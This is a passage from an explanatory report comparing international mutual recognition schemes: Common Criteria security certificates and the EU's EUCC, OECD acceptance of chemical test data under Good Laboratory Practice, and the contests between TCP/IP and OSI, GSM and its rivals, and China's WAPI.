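| Netherlands | 69 | 300 | 142 |
| Germany | 43 | 252 | 76 |
| Canada | 33 | 139 | 0 |
| Japan | 17 | 146 | 0 |
| Twelve others | 73 | 364 | 19 |
| **Total** | **382** | **1,794** | **519** |

The top three countries issued 57% of the certificates in 2024, and the top five issued 76%. Poland issued two and Qatar one, and neither had appeared in jtsec's reports before. jtsec counted none from India, Singapore or Turkey, which had issued 16 in total the year before. Late uploads may explain some of the zeros, since the official portal later showed 398 certificates dated 2024.

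France and the United States issued almost the same number of Common Criteria certificates in 2024, but France had more than twice as many in force, likely because its certificates last longer. Among certificates from mid-2026 in sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable database, an American one runs for two years and French ones for five.

The annual total also varies considerably. It rose from 370 in 2022 to a record 470 in 2023, then fell in 2024, which was still the third-highest year on record, according to Checa's *Common Criteria Statistics 2024*.

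The countries certify different kinds of products. In 2024, the most common profile in Europe was for security chips, with 43% of the products certified under a profile. In North America it was for network devices (42%), and in Asia and Australia for printers and copiers (41%). Chips for bank cards and passports are typically evaluated at a high level, which is why France, the Netherlands and Germany hold 500 of the 519 valid certificates at EAL5 or above. All 186 American certificates follow profiles that have no EAL.

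### Why members recognize less than they used to

The 2000 text covered certificates up to EAL4 for any product. The 2014 text took effect that September, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's computer-security authority. It normally covers certificates only up to EAL2. Members recognize evaluations up to EAL4 only when the product follows a collaborative protection profile, which an international group of vendors, laboratories, member states and academics has written. If a certificate exceeds the limit, other members still recognize the parts of the evaluation up to EAL2.

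The reason was that members did not trust one another's results. The founders had admitted in 2000 that no written method could cover every case and that evaluators would often have to use expert judgment. Evaluations at higher levels require more of it. Two competent laboratories may disagree, for example, about how much time and skill an attacker would need to exploit the same flaw. A collaborative profile specifies what evaluators must test in a given kind of product, which leaves less room for disagreement and lets members accept more of one another's work.

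When the management committee agreed on this direction in September 2012, every nation supported using collaborative profiles to get repeatable and comparable results. Two objected to limiting everything else to EAL2, according to the CCRA (2012) statement, which does not name them. Changing the arrangement required unanimous agreement, so the two presumably dropped their objections or won something in return before 2014.

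The limit affects some members much more than others. Of the 1,794 valid certificates, 999 (56%) claim EAL3 or higher. The United States now has none of these, so it loses nothing, while French and Dutch chip makers have paid for evaluations that distant governments only have to recognize in part.

European governments had already made a separate arrangement for such products. Eight of them, including France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, signed the *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) of SOG-IS, a group of senior officials on information security. It covers EAL1 to EAL4 for all products. It covers higher levels only in agreed technical fields, and only for certification bodies that have given additional proof of competence in that field. Those bodies must also use attack methods that the group has developed together.

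Deeper recognition is easier in this group because it has few members, all from the EU or the European Free Trade Association, and several of them regularly test the same kind of chip. Downs and colleagues would expect a large and varied membership to accept shallower recognition, as the CCRA did when it grew. But size cannot be the whole explanation, since the CCRA later made recognition up to EAL4 possible again through more detailed joint profiles.

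### Whether the consumers free-ride

A consuming state free-rides in Olson and Zeckhauser's sense, because it uses evaluations that other countries' certification bodies have supervised but issues no certificates itself. This costs the issuing countries little, since manufacturers pay for the evaluations and recover the money from their customers, including those in consuming states.

More consumer countries can make certified products cheaper. In an invented example, an evaluation costs €300,000 and the manufacturer sells 6,000 firewalls in five countries, so the evaluation adds €50 to the cost of each firewall. If every country demanded its own evaluation, the five evaluations would add €250. If a sixth country joins as a consumer and buys another 1,500 firewalls, the single shared evaluation adds only €40. atsec (2012), a testing company with laboratories in several countries, made the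 same point about recognition in general, adding that a customer who wants an evaluation outside the arrangement must bear the whole cost.

Consuming states leave others to draft profiles, supervise laboratories and carry out shadow certifications, and jtsec describes the shortage of staff at certification bodies as a major risk for the sector. Consuming states cannot easily supply the visiting experts, who each need two years' experience as a certifier. But turning these states into issuers would not quickly fix the shortage. Poland and Qatar had to set up complete certification bodies to produce three certificates between them in 2024, and they might have done more good by spending the same money on lending staff to a busier country.

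A more serious problem is that consumers depend on checks they cannot make themselves. Under mutual recognition, a manufacturer can have its product certified in any authorizing country. If one certification body is more lenient than the rest, its certificates are just as useful for sales, and its leniency may attract business. A buyer who treats all certificates alike can therefore count only on the standards of the laxest issuer, which is Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule applied to issuers. The founding text allowed a consumer to veto a doubtful applicant, but the consumer would have few people able to recognize one.

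### Cost, delay and uneven laboratories

The harshest critics of the arrangement have worked inside it. In *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), Gerald Krummeck, the head of atsec's German laboratory, wrote that the management committee had "utterly failed" to establish a common and sufficiently high standard for evaluations. Krummeck thought that some members were trying to make up for weak laboratories by writing profiles so detailed that evaluators would only have to follow a checklist. Krummeck argued that products in the same category differ too much for this to work, and that an evaluator, like a doctor, needs experience and common sense. Krummeck proposed licensing competent laboratories, supervising them and requiring them to explain their verdicts.

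One reader replied that the changes were instead meant to address evaluations that took so long and cost so much that some products were no longer on sale by the time they were certified. The reader added that the new approach did not change the search for vulnerabilities, where an evaluator's judgment matters most. Another reader thought evaluations could be repeatable without checklists if laboratories documented their tests well enough for others to redo them, and Krummeck agreed.

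A year later, atsec (2013) found that none of the 119 protection profiles on the official website was a collaborative one. It complained again that nobody had specified what level of competence laboratories and certification bodies needed, or how to oversee them so that their results would be comparable. As a testing company, atsec has a commercial interest in keeping expert judgment central, but its complaint has some merit. Under the 2020 procedure for shadow certification, visitors must look at staff skills and at consistency between laboratories, but they must not review the laboratory's work independently, so they could miss a poor evaluation that was well documented.

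Manufacturers complained mainly about paying twice for certification. Cisco, the network equipment maker, published a reform paper calling for stronger mutual recognition because vendors still had to certify the same product in several regions. Certificates also go out of date quickly. Under EU rules, for instance, a product sold as certified must be strictly identical to the one the laboratory evaluated, which is awkward for software that needs frequent security updates.

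Defenders answer that the cost is small when spread over all the units sold. A 2020 presentation published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, puts it at far less than €1 per unit, and the delay at about one month if the evaluation runs alongside development. The presentation counts more than 200 billion units for somewhat over 3,000 certificates, or roughly 67 million units per certificate. That average must come mostly from chips. But a company that hopes to sell 2,000 specialized firewalls would pay €150 per unit for a €300,000 evaluation. The one-month estimate applies only to manufacturers that plan for certification from the beginning.

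Some governments now offer lighter evaluations with a fixed time limit. France and Germany recognize each other's under an agreement published by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Spain has a comparable scheme called LINCE. jtsec's *Common Criteria Statistics Report for 2022* (2023) says the company started 60 LINCE evaluations and only three under the Common Criteria. The report lists such alternatives, cost, and a lack of capacity at laboratories and certification bodies among the possible reasons for the fall in certificates in 2022.

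### The conflict with the European Union's scheme

The EU's Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, began to apply on 27 February 2025. It builds on the SOG-IS agreement and uses the same technical standards as the CCRA, but its main rating is one of two levels, "substantial" or "high", instead of an EAL. The level depends on how thoroughly the laboratory searched for vulnerabilities. The law also shut down the national schemes that the EUCC replaced, giving them twelve months to finish.

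This created a problem for the CCRA, which recognizes certificates only from certification bodies that a government runs or supervises. The 2000 text accepted non-governmental bodies, but the 2014 text excludes purely commercial ones. According to *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), a procedure issued by the Swedish certification authority CSEC, private bodies were to take over certification in the EU after February 2026. The seven EU countries that issue certificates produced 224 of the world's 382 in 2024, or 59%. If the CCRA had stopped recognizing European certificates, most of the world's supply would have lost its value outside Europe.

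Eurosmart (2023), an association of digital-security companies, warned about this before the law was final. It asked that member states be allowed to keep their existing recognition agreements, mainly the CCRA, until the EUCC had an equivalent. It called the planned switch a "big bang" that could damage vendors' trust.

In March 2025 the CCRA's management committee adopted a coexistence procedure that lets a private certification body in the EU put the CCRA mark on an EUCC certificate if its government approves. CSEC's rules describe how this works in Sweden. The government authority examines the technical competence, security and staffing of the private body and its laboratories, and the results of a pilot certification, before licensing them. It then reviews each certificate for which the private body wants the mark, including the laboratory's full technical report. If it finds a fault,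 it withholds the mark, but the EUCC certificate remains valid in Europe. When other CCRA members reassess Sweden, they may also review at least one certificate from each private body.

Private operation was not entirely new. The CCRA's membership list names a company, TrustCB, as the operator of the Dutch scheme, the third-largest issuer in 2024. But a government may now have to supervise several competing private bodies. It also has to keep enough experts to review technical reports, even though it may no longer issue certificates itself, and this could be a heavy burden for a small authority. The procedure requires an authorizing government to approve the mark, so a private body in a consuming state such as Austria or Finland apparently could not apply to its own government until that government had passed a shadow certification.

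According to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, the national schemes in the EU stopped issuing new certificates at the start of March 2026. Atsec has set up its own private certification body, which has since issued its first EUCC certificate. French certificates from the middle of the year also carry EUCC numbers. In September it was still unclear whether the change had reduced the number of certificates or split the system, which a talk at that month's annual Common Criteria conference, *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), was meant to examine.

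European manufacturers have good reason to want the CCRA mark as well. Over about 25 years, atsec completed more than 238 evaluations under the German, Swedish and Italian schemes, and 52 of the products are on the US government's list of approved products. The proportion ranges from 15 of about 23 evaluated under the Italian scheme to 4 of about 122 under the German one. American buyers want products that meet particular profiles, and a manufacturer that had a chip tested to EAL5 in Germany was probably aiming at a different market. Recognition of a certificate therefore helps a seller only if the evaluation covered what the buyer wanted to know.

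## Chemical safety test data

Governments that regulate chemicals share test data and reach their own verdicts, whereas a Common Criteria certificate already contains a verdict on the product for the buyer. They share the data through Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), a system run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy countries. If a laboratory in Japan tests a new pesticide on rats under the agreed rules, regulators in France and Brazil are legally required to accept the study when they assess that pesticide.

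### The fraud behind the rules

The rules on laboratory quality grew out of an American scandal. In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories in Illinois ran more than a third of the toxicology tests done by private laboratories in the United States. Its staff secretly replaced dead animals with live ones and made up body weights. A regulator who saw only the finished reports had little chance of noticing. In 1976 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found inconsistent data in one of the laboratory's studies and began to examine the others, and in 1983 a court convicted three former employees.

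FDA inspections in the 1970s showed that other studies had fallen short of acceptable practice. The agency responded with regulations on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), completed in 1978. GLP covers how a laboratory lays out its rooms, calibrates equipment, handles animals and archives its records. Its purpose is to let an inspector later reconstruct what the laboratory did.

The OECD set up an expert group on good laboratory practice (GLP) in 1978. According to RQA's *Global Acceptance of Good Laboratory Practice in the 1980s*, the United States led the group, which included 17 member countries and used the FDA's regulations as its starting point. The OECD Council adopted the resulting principles in 1981, together with the decision that created the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system. The principles therefore took much of their content from rules the United States had already written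 for itself.

### Three conditions for acceptance

A participant must accept a study only if it meets three conditions listed by the OECD:

1. **Method.** The laboratory followed the OECD Test Guidelines, which describe how to carry out each kind of test, and the OECD's GLP principles.
2. **Inspection.** A national GLP monitoring programme has inspected the laboratory.
3. **Evaluation of the inspectors.** The OECD has evaluated that national programme and found it satisfactory.

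Evaluating the inspectors serves the same purpose as shadow certification under the Common Criteria. A regulator in Brazil cannot visit every laboratory in Japan, but it can rely on Japanese inspectors if other countries' experts have watched them work. A team evaluates each programme every ten years, half as often as Common Criteria members reassess one another. The OECD postponed all visits planned for 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic.

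The inspection requirement came later than the duty to accept data. In 1989 the Council required members to set up monitoring programmes. According to the Government of Canada, members then had to accept data only from countries that had done so.

OECD membership alone therefore doesn't oblige other countries to accept a member's test data. The OECD's list of all participants, *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes*, shows seven members with no successfully evaluated programme: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg. They must accept other countries' data even though no country has to accept theirs. Iceland and Luxembourg could surely afford a few inspectors, so they may have too few laboratories to make a programme worthwhile.

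Acceptance is also limited to the types of product that a national programme covers. Argentina's programme covers industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides (such as disinfectants), so other countries don't have to accept an Argentine study of a medicine.

### Shared data and national decisions

Suppose a study finds that 10 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight is the highest daily dose that doesn't harm rats. One government divides this by 100 to protect people and sets a limit of 0.1 milligrams. A more cautious one divides it by 300 and sets a limit of about 0.03, and a third bans the chemical. All three have complied with MAD, because they accepted the study. The OECD says that how a country interprets the results is "its own prerogative".

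OECD Council decisions bind every member that does not abstain. According to the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*, the 1981 decision requires members to accept data that meet the conditions, but the Council only recommends that they use the OECD's methods in their own testing. It also only recommends that governments have a minimum set of data before a new chemical goes on sale.

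This division makes agreement easier because governments disagree much more about acceptable risk than about the value of avoiding repeated tests. A common limit for each pesticide would benefit some farmers, manufacturers and consumers in every country and harm others. A government that accepts a foreign rat study keeps its full power to set a stricter or looser limit. Downs and colleagues might call such an agreement shallow because it leaves the most contested decisions alone. But it requires regulators to rely on laboratories they have never inspected, which many probably would not have done otherwise.

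However, data and judgement are not fully separate. If a test guideline doesn't require the laboratory to look for a particular effect, the study may not reveal it, no matter how cautiously a government interprets the results. Whoever writes the guidelines therefore has some influence over national decisions.

MAD also leaves poorer governments with the work of reviewing test results. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* reports that the tests for one new pesticide cost about €21.5 million, while a government needs 1.95 person-years, worth about €168,000, to review the results. Starting from another country's review saves a little over half of that time. A country with no toxicology laboratory can avoid more than 99% of the combined cost of testing and review, but even using another country's review, it needs nearly one person-year of expert work to reach its own decision on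 each pesticide.

The OECD has no inspectors to make countries accept valid studies. According to its *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*, it relies on peer pressure and encourages companies to report any country that rejects a valid study. This makes sense because a company that has to repeat an expensive test has a strong reason to complain.

### How a country outside the OECD joins

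Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have been able to join in two stages. A country first becomes a provisional adherent and must accept data from OECD members and full adherents, although they don't yet have to accept its data. During this stage, it builds its monitoring programme, attends OECD meetings and training on GLP, and sends observers to evaluations in other countries.

Once the programme is running, three experts visit to evaluate it and report to the OECD's working group on GLP. If the group is satisfied, the Council can invite the country to become a full adherent, with the same rights and obligations under MAD as a member. The OECD lists seven full adherents: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

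The order of these stages gives applicants a reason to build real capability. A provisional adherent can already free-ride on other countries' tests, but its own laboratories cannot count on selling studies abroad until its inspectors pass the evaluation. In Olson and Zeckhauser's terms, access to the testing market is a private benefit that can outweigh the temptation to free-ride. The incentive is weak for a country with no laboratories hoping to export.

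The large chemical producers China, Indonesia and Russia are not on the OECD's list of participants. The OECD names all three among the economies whose growing chemical sectors are reducing its members' share of world production.

### What changed in India

India set up its monitoring authority in 2002 and became a full adherent in March 2011. Before that, Indian laboratories that wanted foreign customers had to ask inspectors from the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany or Belgium to certify them. This was expensive, and only some countries accepted the data. The Department of Science and Technology's *Impact Analysis of National GLP Program* gives the number of certified laboratories up to 2020, and the department (2026) has published a more recent list.

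| Date | Certified laboratories in India |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 4 |
| 2010 | 15 |
| April 2020 | 50 |
| May 2026 | 57 |

At least four of the 57 certificates on the latest list had already passed their expiry dates, perhaps because renewals were pending.

The number of studies grew faster than the number of laboratories. *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Authority (NCGMA)*, from the Indian research institute IMPRI, reports that it more than quadrupled, from 2,961 in 2010 to 12,808 in 2018. The laboratories had customers in 48 countries and employed about 3,000 people, more than twice as many as before full adherence.

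MAD probably explains some of the growth, but not all of it. The number of laboratories almost quadrupled between 2004 and 2010, before other countries had to accept their data. Indian companies commissioned 40% to 50% of the studies, and Indian regulators had begun to require GLP for some approvals, which would have created work for laboratories even without foreign customers. The department's review also isn't independent, because the monitoring authority commissioned it from the Quality Council of India, which helps manage the authority's inspections. The review is also inconsistent about whether pharmaceuticals or pesticides accounted for 70% of the studies.

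India's experience shows roughly how much capability full adherence requires. In March 2020 the authority had 28 inspectors, ten of whom were observers. The laboratories bore a much larger burden. The 36 that reported their spending had invested 11.4 billion rupees after adopting GLP, compared with an initial 4.5 billion.

### The estimate of €309 million a year

The OECD estimates that its chemical safety programme, of which Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) is the main part, saves governments and companies about €309 million a year. This figure is the cost of the duplicate work avoided minus the cost of running the programme.

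| Item | € million a year |
|---|---|
| Pesticide tests not repeated | 206.9 |
| Biocide tests not repeated | 61.3 |
| Tests avoided for new industrial chemicals | 44.7 |
| Common formats for pesticide applications and reviews | 4.2 |
| Tests avoided for existing industrial chemicals | 0.8 |
| **Total savings** | **317.9** |
| Secretariat, and delegates' time and travel | −8.4 |
| **Net savings** | **309.5** |

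Two-thirds of the total comes from pesticides. Companies introduce 11 new ones a year, and testing them all once costs 11 × €21.5 million = €236.5 million. The OECD assumes that a company sells each pesticide in an average of 3.5 regions, so another 2.5 regions need the data after the first. It also assumes that, without MAD, each of those regions would reject 35% of the data and require new tests. The saving is therefore €236.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 = €206.9 million.

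The 35% figure affects the estimate most and is the hardest to check, because it concerns what would happen without MAD. The OECD took it from a 2018 survey of manufacturers, who benefit from the system. If the true share for pesticides and biocides were 20%, the net saving would fall to about €195 million. The OECD considers its figure conservative, since governments would be unlikely to accept 65% of the data from tests that used a different method. That argument is reasonable, and a higher rejection rate would raise the estimate considerably.

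The estimate also leaves out large costs and benefits. The costs exclude national inspectors' salaries and what laboratories spend to comply with GLP, although countries would probably have paid for some of this under their own rules. The benefits exclude medicines, for which the survey answers were inconsistent, and the sales that companies would otherwise lose while waiting for repeated tests. They also exclude the value of sparing roughly 32,700 laboratory animals each year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone.

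The previous estimate, published in 2010, was €177 million. Nearly half of the increase since then comes from counting biocides for the first time, so it doesn't show an equal gain in the system's effectiveness. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* page still uses the €309 million figure, which is based on data from 2016 to 2018.

Almost all of the measured savings go to companies, which helps explain why the chemical industry has supported the system so strongly. Governments save only about €2.2 million, from sharing their reviews of pesticides.

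### Suspected fraud under the new rules

GLP has not ended allegations of fraud. *Animal welfare provisions and Good Laboratory Practice* (February 2020), a statement by Germany's federal institute for risk assessment (BfR), reported that local authorities had withdrawn the operating licence of a test site belonging to LPT, a Hamburg laboratory company, because they suspected breaches of animal welfare law. Media reports also accused LPT of manipulating study results, and the German states, which are responsible for GLP inspections, were investigating.

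The campaign group PAN Europe (2020) alleged that LPT had replaced dead animals with live ones and recorded tumours as inflammations. It also calculated that LPT had carried out at least one in seven of the GLP studies that regulators used to renew approval of the weedkiller glyphosate in 2017. Under MAD, any false study among them could have influenced decisions far beyond Germany.

In March 2020, the European regulators reassessing glyphosate responded that they would reject LPT's studies if investigators proved fraud or if serious doubts arose about the laboratory's procedures, according to *AGG about fraud suspicion* (2020), published by Ctgb, the Dutch pesticide authority. Until then, they regarded the matter as only a suspicion. This approach protects a laboratory from losing business over an unproven accusation, but regulators in other countries may have to wait for the local inspectors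 to finish. They can press for an answer under MAD, which lets a participant with good reason ask another whether a particular laboratory complies with GLP.

Critics think GLP has problems that better inspection would not fix. ENSSER, a European network of scientists, argues that GLP does not guarantee the scientific quality of a study, and that laboratories have an incentive to please the manufacturers who pay them. GLP was never meant to judge whether a study addresses the right question. Good records make fraud riskier, but they don't remove the incentive, because the manufacturer still chooses and pays the laboratory.

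A regulator with enough staff can also act directly against a foreign laboratory. The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* (2025), a consultancy's newsletter, describes a Chinese laboratory that received an FDA warning letter over the integrity of its data and then suspended all its FDA-related safety testing until the end of 2027. China does not take part in MAD, so a smaller country has no duty to accept a study from a Chinese laboratory. But that country also has no OECD-evaluated inspectorate in China to ask about the study.

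## Internet and wireless protocols

The rules on aviation, security certificates and chemical tests spread mainly because governments agreed on them. With computer networks and wireless devices, governments sometimes agreed on one standard while people were already using another. A protocol is a set of rules that devices follow to exchange data, so it is more useful when many other devices follow it. This made it hard for governments to replace a protocol that already had users, even when they had a formal agreement or a large market.

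### Why TCP/IP prevailed over OSI

In 1977, representatives of the British computer industry proposed that ISO write common protocols for connecting computers of any make. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) explains that they wanted to open up a market that IBM and the telephone monopolies intended to dominate. The project, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), divided communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top, so that separate committees could work on each.

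Every OSI standard had to pass through four stages, and any interested party could take part. Hundreds of engineers attended the meetings, where even the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply" caused complaints. In the most serious dispute, computer scientists wanted to send each packet of data separately, while telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first, as in a phone call. The committees included both options, which made OSI larger and more complicated.

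The rival protocols, TCP/IP, grew out of a failed attempt at formal agreement. In 1975, an international group chaired by the American computer scientist Vint Cerf submitted a protocol to the telephone standards body, which rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf resigned from the group and joined Bob Kahn at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. They developed TCP/IP with a small community of ARPA contractors, and the government paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting its network's old protocol, so contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected.

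TCP/IP spread partly because one government had paid for it and forced its own contractors to use it. It also had practical advantages. A university could install working code and reach other users immediately, and anyone could read and implement the protocols free of charge, while ISO sold the standards for its rival OSI protocols. At a 1989 meeting in Europe, an OSI supporter received a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?"

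In *OSI*, a response to Russell's article, the network engineer Chiappa (2013) accepts most of this history but thinks it puts too much weight on the standards process and too little on TCP/IP's head start in deployment. The two explanations are compatible, because the slow drafting gave TCP/IP more years to gain users.

### The American mandate

For most of the 1980s, governments expected OSI to prevail. The US Commerce Department published a purchasing standard called GOSIP in August 1988. From 15 August 1990, federal agencies had to specify its OSI protocols in contracts for network products. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), the second version, added protocols, which became compulsory in contracts begun after 3 October 1992.

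The mandate was weak. Agencies could buy other protocols as well "for the indefinite future", and an agency's head could waive the requirement if it would harm the agency's mission or cause a major financial loss that savings elsewhere in government did not offset.

In the month the rule took effect, Cerf and Mills (1990) wrote in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* that it applied to new networks and major upgrades, and that NIST, the standards agency responsible for the rule and Mills's employer, had no duty to enforce it. They thought an immediate and complete move to OSI was unrealistic because so many people already used TCP/IP, few commercial OSI products were available, and the OSI standards for routing, network management and directories were unfinished.

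TCP/IP kept spreading inside the government, and officials convened a panel to find out why. In *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, Bradner (1994) welcomed the panel's draft recommendation that agencies treat Internet standards as equal to those of recognized international bodies. The panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs (NIST, 1994). In May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) ended the requirement to specify OSI after less than five years.

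### How an installed base resists a better standard

A simplified example shows why such a mandate may achieve little. Suppose 100 offices use an old protocol that is worth 10 to each office, plus 0.2 for every other office it can reach. A new protocol is worth 20, plus 0.2 for every other office that has it, but switching costs 5.

| One office's choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stays, as everyone else does | 10 + (99 × 0.2) | 29.8 |
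| Switches alone | 20 − 5 | 15.0 |
| Switches along with everyone else | 20 + (99 × 0.2) − 5 | 34.8 |

All 100 offices would gain if they switched together, but any office that switched alone would lose 14.8. It would gain 10 from the better protocol, but lose 5 to the switching cost and 19.8 in connections. Those connections come from the installed base, meaning the equipment and users that a standard already has. Because of the installed base, even a new office with no equipment to replace would choose the old protocol, which would be worth 30 to it, while the new one would be worth 20.

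If 38 offices switched for good, the next office would get 22.6 from switching and 22.2 from staying, so it would switch and the rest would follow. But if the 38 bought the new protocol and also kept the old one, as GOSIP allowed, the next office could still reach everyone through the old protocol. It would therefore stay until 75 others had the new one.

According to Bradner, many governments besides the American one had requirements like GOSIP. A state with few network engineers that followed such a rule early risked paying for scarce products and replacing them later. If it waited, it could adopt TCP/IP after others had fixed many of its faults. It would have had no say in TCP/IP's design, but it would also have had little say in OSI's unless it could send experts to years of meetings. Only ten countries sent delegates to OSI's first full meeting in 1978.

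### The European commitment to GSM

European governments had more success with mobile phones. During the 1980s, many Western European countries had analogue networks that did not work with their neighbours'. In 1982, CEPT, the association of European postal and telecommunications authorities, set up a working party to develop a common digital system, which became GSM.

France held out longest against the radio design that most of the others preferred. *All agreed*, a company history from Ericsson, attributes the resistance to the French manufacturer Alcatel and says it lasted until the others were clearly going to proceed regardless. The French then proposed a few minor improvements, which the rest accepted. The others' ability to proceed without France resembles Gruber's go-it-alone power, though they made a small concession that let France join without embarrassment. The Science Museum's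 *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987* describes a promise by Britain, France, Germany and Italy that their operators would cooperate to offer commercial service by 1991.

Fifteen operators from 13 countries then signed a memorandum of understanding in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987, according to GSMA's *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007). Each promised that its next network would use the agreed standard and open in 1991. Stephen Temple, who led the drafting, told Ericsson's historians that the commitment to the standard created a market manufacturers could plan for, and that the deadline gave the project momentum. The memorandum also covered timetables for buying equipment and principles for setting charges. According to CEPT, a European directive that year required member states to reserve radio frequencies for the system by 1 January 1991.

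The signatories were in a similar position to the 38 offices that switched for good. Manufacturers could invest in mass production because they knew that large buyers would need equipment by a certain date. Under GOSIP, by contrast, an agency could comply and still rely on TCP/IP. The European operators also had less of an installed base to overcome, because digital networks needed new phones and equipment under any standard. *GSM MOU* (Temple 2007) describes the German operator Mannesmann as critical to the supply of handsets because it had no other choice.

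In *The GSM standard*, Pelkmans likewise gives a central role to how public and private organizations coordinated the project. Smaller or poorer countries also took part. Portugal and Ireland were among the original 13 countries, so they helped set the terms and could buy the same equipment as Germany and France.

### Subscribers around the world

GSM quickly spread beyond Europe. By the end of 1993, 70 operators from 48 countries had signed the memorandum, according to Ericsson. By May 2001, nearly 40% of GSM customers were outside Europe, and China had the most GSM customers of any country, at 82.4 million (GSM Association, 2001). ITU's *Third-Generation (3G) Mobile* (2003) compares the main digital systems at the end of 2002.

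| System | Subscribers | Where people used it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM | 788 million | 169 countries |
| CDMA | 147 million | 61% in the Americas, 37% in Asia and the Pacific |
| TDMA | 109 million | Mainly the Americas |
| PDC | 60 million | Japan only |

GSM had about 71% of these subscribers, three times as many as its American rivals CDMA and TDMA combined. By 2007 it served more than 2.5 billion people. The head of China Mobile, then the world's largest operator, credited GSM's economies of scale with making phones affordable for ordinary people.

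It is harder to show that Europe was right to require a single standard. The United States let operators choose, and several systems covered nearly the whole country. Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003), in *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, point out that phones on different systems can still call one another if the networks connect. A common standard therefore matters less for phone calls than it did for the 100 offices, although it helps travellers and makes equipment cheaper. CDMA also succeeded despite GSM's lead and offered better data services. Harald Gruber and Frank Verboven found that a single standard sped up the spread of analogue mobile phones but had no significant effect on digital ones. They suggest that the benefits of competition between digital systems cancelled out the advantages of a common standard.

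*Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (Cabral and Salant, 2009) adds that firms sharing a standard may free-ride on one another's research. Suppose an improvement is worth 100 to each of two firms that share a standard, and the rival has a 40% chance of finding it. A firm's own success matters only in the other 60% of cases, so it is worth 60 on average. If the firms keep separate standards for now, the one with better technology can demand more when they eventually agree on a common one, say 120 while the other gets 80. Success is then worth 120 when the rival fails. When the rival also succeeds, it is worth 20, because the firm gets 100 instead of 80. The average is 80 rather than 60, so each firm has more reason to do research.

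Third-generation phones partly support this argument. Europe's third-generation system, WCDMA, used coding schemes derived from CDMA, so European operators benefited from the competition that European rules had prevented at home. The European Union also required members to introduce third-generation services by January 2002, but few did. By January 2003, WCDMA had about 160,000 subscribers worldwide, while the upgraded American system, CDMA2000, had almost 32 million. WCDMA eventually overtook CDMA2000, so Europe's early choice caused a delay but not a lasting failure.

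### What later adopters of GSM gained

States that adopted GSM after Europe had shown that it worked benefited from falling prices, a wide choice of suppliers and phones that worked abroad. Choosing a standard early was riskier. By 2003, operators in Bolivia, Mexico and Argentina that had built TDMA networks were adding GSM networks on top of them.

Waiting also made sense when third-generation (3G) mobile networks arrived. European operators had paid or promised about $101 billion for licences by the end of 2002, but fewer than 0.4% of the world's mobile subscribers used the licensed systems. No African country had issued a licence. ITU's analysts told countries that had not yet issued licences that there might be no hurry, and suggested upgrading their existing networks first.

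This advice was practical because the older phones still worked and were getting cheaper. Second-generation systems still had 46.4% of the market in 2016, according to Compass Lexecon's *Economic Impact of Technology Standards* (2018). But their users had much slower data connections, a serious drawback in countries where few people had any other way to get online.

### China's wireless security protocol

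By the early 2000s China had a huge market for communications equipment but relied heavily on standards designed elsewhere. In 2003 it announced WAPI, a security protocol for Wi-Fi networks. Apart from WAPI, the Chinese wireless standard was very similar to the one from the IEEE, an engineering association based in the United States. WAPI was meant to replace the weak security of early Wi-Fi, but the IEEE was already preparing its own replacement, 802.11i, which it completed in June 2004.

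China planned to make WAPI a national requirement on 1 June 2004. The rule would have affected companies such as Intel, and the United States and other countries complained strongly (China Daily, 2005). China suspended the requirement before the deadline. Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006) describes a standoff with Washington in which China backed down.

China then sought ISO approval for WAPI. It wanted delegates to consider WAPI and 802.11i together, but the relevant group refused and asked them to vote on 802.11i. The Chinese delegation complained of unfair treatment. When voting ended in March 2006, 86% of members supported 802.11i and 22% supported WAPI, according to InformationWeek. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* reports that eight of 25 members (32%) supported WAPI. The two sources may have counted different groups of members, but WAPI lost on either count. China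 appealed, then walked out of the appeal meeting in the Czech Republic that June.

Opponents had a commercial interest, but the lack of openness in WAPI's security design was also a major concern among voters. China had kept the encryption method secret until January 2006, according to the Linux kernel's documentation, so outside engineers had little time to examine it before the vote. China submitted WAPI again in October 2009 and won a majority vote the following January. The American and British standards bodies objected that a separate standard would not stay consistent with the IEEE's updates. By then, equipment makers around the world had been using 802.11i for years, and the vote did not displace it.

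China's large home market allowed it to develop its own standard, press foreign companies to support it and keep using it at home after the defeat, as Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006) reported. It did not allow China to impose the standard abroad. Even with the requirement in force, Chinese manufacturers would have needed to support the IEEE's standard in the laptops they exported. In the coordination game, China could use its preferred standard alone, but a trade dispute with the United States made that much less attractive.

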